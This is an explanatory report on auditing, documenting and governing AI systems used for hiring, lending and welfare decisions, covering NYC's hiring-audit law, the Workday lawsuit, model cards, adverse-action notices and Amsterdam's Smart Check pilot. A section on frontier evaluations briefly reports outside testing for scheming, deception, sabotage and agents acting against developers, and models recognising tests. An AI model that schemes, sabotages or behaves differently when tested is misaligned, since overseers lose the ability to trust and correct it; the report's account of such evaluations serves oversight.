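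In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

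Timko and Schmidt add, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that the 17 problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits. The Comptroller's staff did not establish that all 17 were breaches. But all 32 companies had at least published something, so the comparison probably understates non-compliance among all employers.

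The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it mostly waited for complaints because its resources were limited. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also reported few complaints, but this is poor evidence of compliance because most test calls were misdirected and applicants who receive no notice may never learn that a tool was involved.

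The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still contain only the figures described above.

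### Evidence from a lawsuit

People who suspect bias can also sue. In American courts, this can lead to discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. If a demand succeeds, the plaintiffs' experts can examine decision records and internal documents that the company would not normally publish.

The leading case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. Derek Mobley alleged that the screening tools Workday supplies to employers discriminated by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which could make it liable as their agent.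 Local Law 144, by contrast, does not make suppliers responsible for an audit.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she considered the critical issue to be whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40, meaning that it disadvantaged them, intentionally or not. Lin held that common evidence could address this, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The case could therefore produce evidence about age, which Local Law 144 does not cover, including evidence from employers whose tools fall outside that law.

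Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law did not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument earlier in 2026, HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026, the judge mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the case. According to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the laws could apply because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools at its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. One applicant's disability claim also survived after the applicant added details of alleged discrimination by proxy.

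On 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. About three years after the case began, the court had mainly decided who may sue, whom they may sue and under which laws, but had not decided whether the tools discriminate.

Lawsuits are therefore a slow source of evidence. Applicants also have to make a plausible case before they see any internal data, and a settlement or confidentiality order can keep what they find from the public. But private cases have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws.

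### Evaluators with inside access

Some developers of large AI models give outside evaluators much deeper access than Local Law 144 requires, but for a different purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

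Evaluators with this much access see confidential material, so readers need to know what the published version omits. METR states in its report that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any removals the report notes.

METR took a similar approach when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the evaluators saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They try to indicate where their conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. METR also published both the original and updated reviews and explained the differences. Employers in New York, by contrast, sometimes replaced an old audit with a new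 one at the same web address.

A lender cannot learn from these evaluations whether a model is biased. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as covering strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI named autonomy, deception, laboratory biology and offensive cybersecurity among the subjects of outside testing, but not bias in decisions about people. The evaluations involve explainability only indirectly, when evaluators read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. A lender that uses one of these models to assess applicants would still have to commission its own bias audit, and the auditors could probably only query the model and examine the lender's decision records.

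## Telling users and affected people what is not known

Before deciding how to use a model, an organisation that buys it needs to know what tests and audits have left unknown. An applicant who is refused needs to know why, and to have some idea of what would change the decision.

### Documents for organisations that use a model

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record a dataset's purpose, whom it covers, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses suit it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, which state a model's intended use, test results and known limitations, ideally with separate results for each group of people. A datasheet for the lender's records would show that they include few recent immigrants, and a model card would show how well the model estimates those applicants' risk. Developers of the largest models publish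 longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model.

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on their most powerful new models, covering significant limitations and effects on fairness and bias. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking that pledge.

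Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply similar information. Their instructions will have to cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Providers will also have to help deployers interpret the output. The article sets no minimum sample size for a group's results, so a provider could report a figure based on very few people. Under the European Union's postponed timetable, these duties will apply to the lender's model from December 2027.

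### How much developers disclose

Developers often leave out a model's limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the limitations section less often than other sections. When they did complete it, they wrote at length, averaging 161 words in the top 1,000 cards.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that only 16.7% of about 97,940 models had documented technical limitations, and 9.8% had a safety risk assessment. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe, so its automated count probably missed some information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how detailed 100 model cards were. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability.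 Many mentioned bias and limitations, but few discussed them in detail.

The developers of the best-known models also differ in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they publish. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored in the mid-40s, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

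The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. The fall is probably due in part to a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But some companies had also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the models' risks at release. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

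Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on the index, on average, as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks, so they may demand more information. A lender could also make disclosure a condition of purchase. Developers also get credit on the index for admitting that they lack certain information and naming who has it, which is a good practice for suppliers to copy. But a high score shows only that a company publishes a lot, not that its model is fair or well understood.

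### What recent system cards disclose

The bias results in current system cards are of limited use to a lender. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports results on political even-handedness, election integrity and the BBQ question-answering benchmark. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. None of these tests measures whether the model would treat two otherwise identical loan applicants alike.

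Google's model cards can be vague about limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says model cards provide essential information, including known limitations. But for limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. A robotics model's card, published in July (Google DeepMind, 2026), likewise refers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This avoids repetition, but two models may not fail in the same ways. An older card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, says the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations" of foundation models, the large models on which many products are built.

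The clearest statements of uncertainty concern dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and asks readers to also consider the limits of OpenAI's monitoring and evidence that the model can recognise tests. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. These statements help readers judge how far to trust the safety results, but a lender cannot use them to write instructions for its loan officers.

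### Rewriting "may exhibit bias"

A warning that a model "may exhibit bias" applies to every model, so it gives the lender nothing to act on. If a supplier had tested its credit model on 10,000 applicants, it could publish this instead:

| Information | Statement in the model card |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of applicants refused at a risk threshold of 20% |
| Groups tested | 5,000 women and 5,000 men; 800 people over 60 and 9,200 younger people |
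| Result | No statistically significant difference by sex or age |
| Smallest gap the test would probably have detected | 1.7 percentage points by sex, 3.5 by age |
| Not tested | Ethnicity, disability, combinations such as women over 60, and false positive rates |
| Uses ruled out | Business loans, tenant screening, and any other threshold without a new test |

The detectable gaps assume a usual refusal rate of 10%, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The lender can see from this statement that the test would probably have missed a gap of 2 points for people over 60. If it has many older customers, it should run a larger test on its own records. It should also test again before lowering the threshold to 15% during a recession.

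### What refused applicants are owed

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, has stated in a circular that this duty also applies when another company supplies the lender's model.

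The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so the CFPB's withdrawal of many guidance documents in 2025 did not remove it. The regulation changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which removes the duty. One eliminates the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, so applicants have less scope under Regulation B to challenge a reason that harms their group.

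The European Union's main ruling on explanations concerns a phone contract that cost €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment of 27 February 2025, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" (quoted by datenschutz notizen) so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

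Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, so it already applies, but only to decisions that count as automated under that law. A lender whose officers genuinely decide each case may not be covered.

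Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* quotes the Article as giving that person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

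It is unclear whether refused applicants can use Article 86 yet, so a cautious lender would answer their requests now. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not expressly postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the lender's model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

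### Choosing the main reasons

The lender can meet these duties only if it can identify the real reasons for a refusal. If it uses a neural network, it might list the inputs with the highest attribution scores, but retraining the network can change their order. An interpretable model avoids this problem, but the lender still has to decide which reasons count as the main ones.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant from the earlier additive-model example, using illustrative averages. A positive gap means that the input raised this applicant's risk more than it raised the comparison group's.

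| Input | Applicant's reading | Gap from all applicants | Gap from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Past missed payments | +1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Time in current job | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The first comparison gives missed payments as the main reason, and the second gives the debt ratio. Both reasons are accurate, but the debt ratio is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time. The lender should use the same method for everyone, or two applicants with identical files could receive different reasons. The notice may still not help much, because the commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

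### Telling people what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to give people useful information without explaining a model's internal workings. For the lender, the method works as follows:

1. Fix the inputs that the applicant cannot change, such as past missed payments.
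2. Search for the smallest change to the other inputs that lowers the predicted risk below the threshold. Somebody has to decide how to compare changes, such as an extra €100 of income and one point off the debt ratio.
3. Run the model on the changed application to confirm the result.

This explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that it reports what the model does with the changed inputs, but the change may not make sense in real life. The refused applicant earns €2,400 a month and spends 45% of it, €1,080, on debt. If the model would approve an income of €3,100 with the debt ratio still at 45%, a simple search might report that figure. But a pay rise would also lower the debt ratio. If the model's curves are roughly straight over this range, an income of about €2,720 would be enough, so the reported figure would be €380 a month higher than necessary.

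There are usually several counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to report. It could truthfully tell an applicant that lower debts would have led to approval without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the applicant spends a year paying off debt and the lender retrains its model in the meantime, the new model may still refuse them. The lender should say how long the information will stay valid, or promise to honour it for a fixed period.

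### Whether disclosure changes what people do

There is little direct evidence that documentation makes people use models more safely. *What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment that added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, after which downloads rose moderately. This suggests that documentation may influence which models people choose, but not that they use those models more carefully.

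Warnings can fail even when people receive them just before making decisions. In Gaudeul's study, human resources and banking staff who were warned about discrimination were no less likely to follow the biased model than the fair one.

Disclosure can even make people who disclose behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who did not have to, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. The experiment did not involve AI, but a supplier that has warned its customers about bias might feel less obliged to reduce it.

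Critics also object that a disclaimer can shift responsibility without reducing harm. Wan and colleagues' results give this some support. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which the researchers note can help a company defend itself in court, but only four published risk tests at release. A supplier might state that customers must test for bias, knowing that a small lender has too few applicants to do so. If the model then treats a minority unfairly, the supplier can point to its warning, and the lender can say it relied on the supplier.

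Disclosure is more likely to reduce harm if the recipient can act on it. A lender can follow an instruction not to change the threshold, and an applicant can use a target debt ratio or an address for appeals. A notice that "automated systems can make mistakes" helps neither. If the supplier knows that a use is unsafe, it can often do more than warn about it, for example by blocking untested thresholds in the software.

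## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw a model

After explaining, testing and documenting its model, the lender still has to decide whether to use it. Putting off the decision means continuing with the current process, which has its own errors and biases. Several official frameworks describe how to decide, but each organisation chooses for itself how much bias or unexplained error to accept.

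### The frameworks in force

The most general framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and applies to any sector. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

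ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess risks, assess how their AI systems affect people, and carry out internal audits. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but a certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, not that its model is fair.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance for American banks known as SR 11-7. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers models like the lender's default model but not generative AI, such as the language model that reads applicants' letters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*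 (2026) also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI.

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and AI agents, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework sets no enforceable standards either, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

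The table matches the main steps of a decision to the relevant parts of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) and the Federal Reserve's guidance.

| Step | NIST | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Rank uses | Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | Give more oversight to models that matter more to the bank |
| Set limits | Decide on risk tolerances, and record risks that nobody can measure | Set performance thresholds |
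| Compare | Consider alternatives that don't use AI | Benchmark against other models |
| Try out | Test in conditions similar to real use | Validate before first use, or limit use until validation is complete |
| Monitor | Track behaviour in use, and evaluate bias | Compare outputs with real outcomes |
| Correct or stop | Let people appeal, and make someone responsible for switching the system off | Adjust or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected |

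### Ranking uses by harm

The lender should start with the uses in which an error would do most harm, whatever technology they involve. According to OCC (2026), for example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's summary lists other factors, including how easily the bank can reverse a decision and how much the system does without a person. By these criteria, a model that refuses loans is a much higher priority than one that sorts applications into queues.

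The Federal Reserve's guidance would produce a different ranking, because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Suppose the lender's model refuses half of a 40-person minority when the usual refusal rate is 10%. The 16 extra refusals cost the lender almost nothing, so the fault could look immaterial if faults are ranked by the lender's losses. The lender therefore needs a second ranking, based on harm to applicants.

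### Setting limits before seeing results

People who have spent years on a model will find reasons to accept a disappointing result, so the lender should set its limits before testing. Suppose it will tolerate a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the refusal rates of a minority and everyone else. The minority makes up a fifth of applicants, and the lender runs a trial on 2,350 applications, about 12 weeks' worth. If it refuses 10% of the majority, the rule could work like this:

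| Gap measured in the trial | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 points | Continue |
| 3 points | −0.3 to 6.3 points | Extend the trial to a fixed date |
| 9 points | 5.2 to 12.8 points | Stop |

The middle row causes the most trouble. The lender should decide in advance what happens if the result is still unclear on the final date. For a model that refuses loans, the safer default is to return to the old process, unless that process is known to be worse.

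A 12-week trial also can't show who will default. The lender should record that defaults have not been measured and set a later date for checking them.

### Comparing the model with people

A model with a 3-point gap between groups may be an improvement if loan officers produce a 6-point gap. NIST advises comparing a system with the human process it will replace, but concedes that this is hard to do systematically because people and AI systems perform tasks differently.

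The cleanest comparison is a shadow test, in which the model scores applications while officers decide them without seeing the scores. Both assess the same applicants, so a difference in their results can't come from a change in who applied. No loan decision depends on the model, so a serious fault in it harms no one. But a shadow test does not show how officers behave once they can see the scores.

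A lender can test a model in a limited pilot, for example by using it in one branch, for loans under €5,000, and letting officers overrule it. If the pilot goes well, it supports using the model for similar loans in similar branches. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

### Monitoring, appeals and switching off

Monitoring should cover each group the lender tested and the mix of applicants, because a change in the mix can create a gap between groups even if the model stays the same. A single alarm should normally lead to an investigation rather than immediate withdrawal, since repeated tests produce false alarms. Monitoring averages is not enough, and the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm.

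NIST recommends including appeals in the evaluation of a system. Suppose a lender's officers reverse 30 of 200 appealed refusals, and 20 of those 30 involve income earned abroad. The lender has found a probable fault that its group statistics might never have shown, and it can send all applications involving foreign income to an officer while it investigates.

Switching a model off is easy only if something can replace it. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that American examiners now ask about kill switches in routine examinations. At ten minutes each, the lender's 10,000 applications a year would take officers 1,667 hours, slightly more than one full-time post. A lender that has cut that post and let its officers lose practice can't withdraw the model quickly, whatever its policy. It should therefore have its officers practise working without the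 model for a day.

### Smart Check: purpose and design

Amsterdam followed most of these practices with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. When the city began designing it in 2019, caseworkers were referring suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found real errors. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

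Amsterdam had reason to be careful because a national scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The authorities had used an algorithm to profile risk and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine so that staff could see how each input affected a score. The 15 inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcode.

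Smart Check flagged benefit applications for possible investigation, but employees decided who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

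The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

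A simple calculation supports the council's concern. If 3% of 1,600 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 38 correctly and 155 wrongly. The city was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, but a screening model will still produce many false alarms when what it screens for is rare.

### Smart Check: tests and pilot

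The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern.

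The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose 40 of 100 Western records and 60 of 100 non-Western records are labelled "worth investigating". Counting each labelled Western record as 1.25 records and each labelled non-Western record as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. The weights are swapped for the unlabelled records, with 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western, so nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. The inputs that stand in for nationality then have less influence on the score.

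| Process | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, past applications | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch applicants and people with non-Western nationality |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organisations, also found that full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had never tested for it.

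After internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the training records carried the "worth investigating" label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If 7% of applications really deserved investigation and half of the training records did, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true probability of about 9%:

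Odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would arise by chance about once in 13 pilots. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would arise about once in 200. The city was right to take the result seriously, but the pilot was too small to measure the bias precisely.

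Accounts also differ on how the city compared the pilot with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the evidence that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers depends on earlier applications, which may have differed from those in the pilot.

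The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In its register, the city now lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model assesses applications better than staff can.

### Whether the safeguards worked

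Amsterdam found one bias in testing, before anyone was affected, and another in its pilot, before expanding the system. This was a success compared with Rotterdam, which told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Amsterdam had not set a rule in advance for what to do with an unclear result. Such a rule might have prevented the disagreement between the team and the official, who had seen the same figures.

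Critics say the project should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave women with a migration background worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by patterns in others' past behaviour at all. Bias tests cannot answer that objection, so it should be considered when first deciding whether to build a system, a step NIST recommends. Amsterdam's city council, however, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin the pilot.

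Others think the city held the model to a stricter standard than its staff. When the city stopped using Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically. The city promised a report on the bias but has postponed publishing it several times.

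This criticism is fair, but it applies more to what the city did afterwards than to the decision to stop. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, so it had failed even if it was no more biased than the caseworkers. The same evidence gave the city a reason to fix its human process, which it could have done without a model.

### Keeping a model in a limited role

An organisation can also keep a model but restrict what it does. Jobindex, the Danish job portal, lets its model suggest candidates but leaves the choice to recruiters. The recruiters' lists were most balanced by gender when they combined the model's suggestions with their own searches.

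The lender could let its model approve loans but not refuse them. If the model would refuse 1,000 of 10,000 applicants a year, officers would decide those cases afresh, which would take 1,500 hours at 1.5 hours each. An unexplained model error could then no longer cause a refusal by itself. However, a group that the model wrongly flags would still wait longer and answer more questions. In Amsterdam, too, a person made every final decision, but a wrong flag could still lead to an investigation. The lender should therefore continue to measure who gets sent to an officer, as well as who gets refused.
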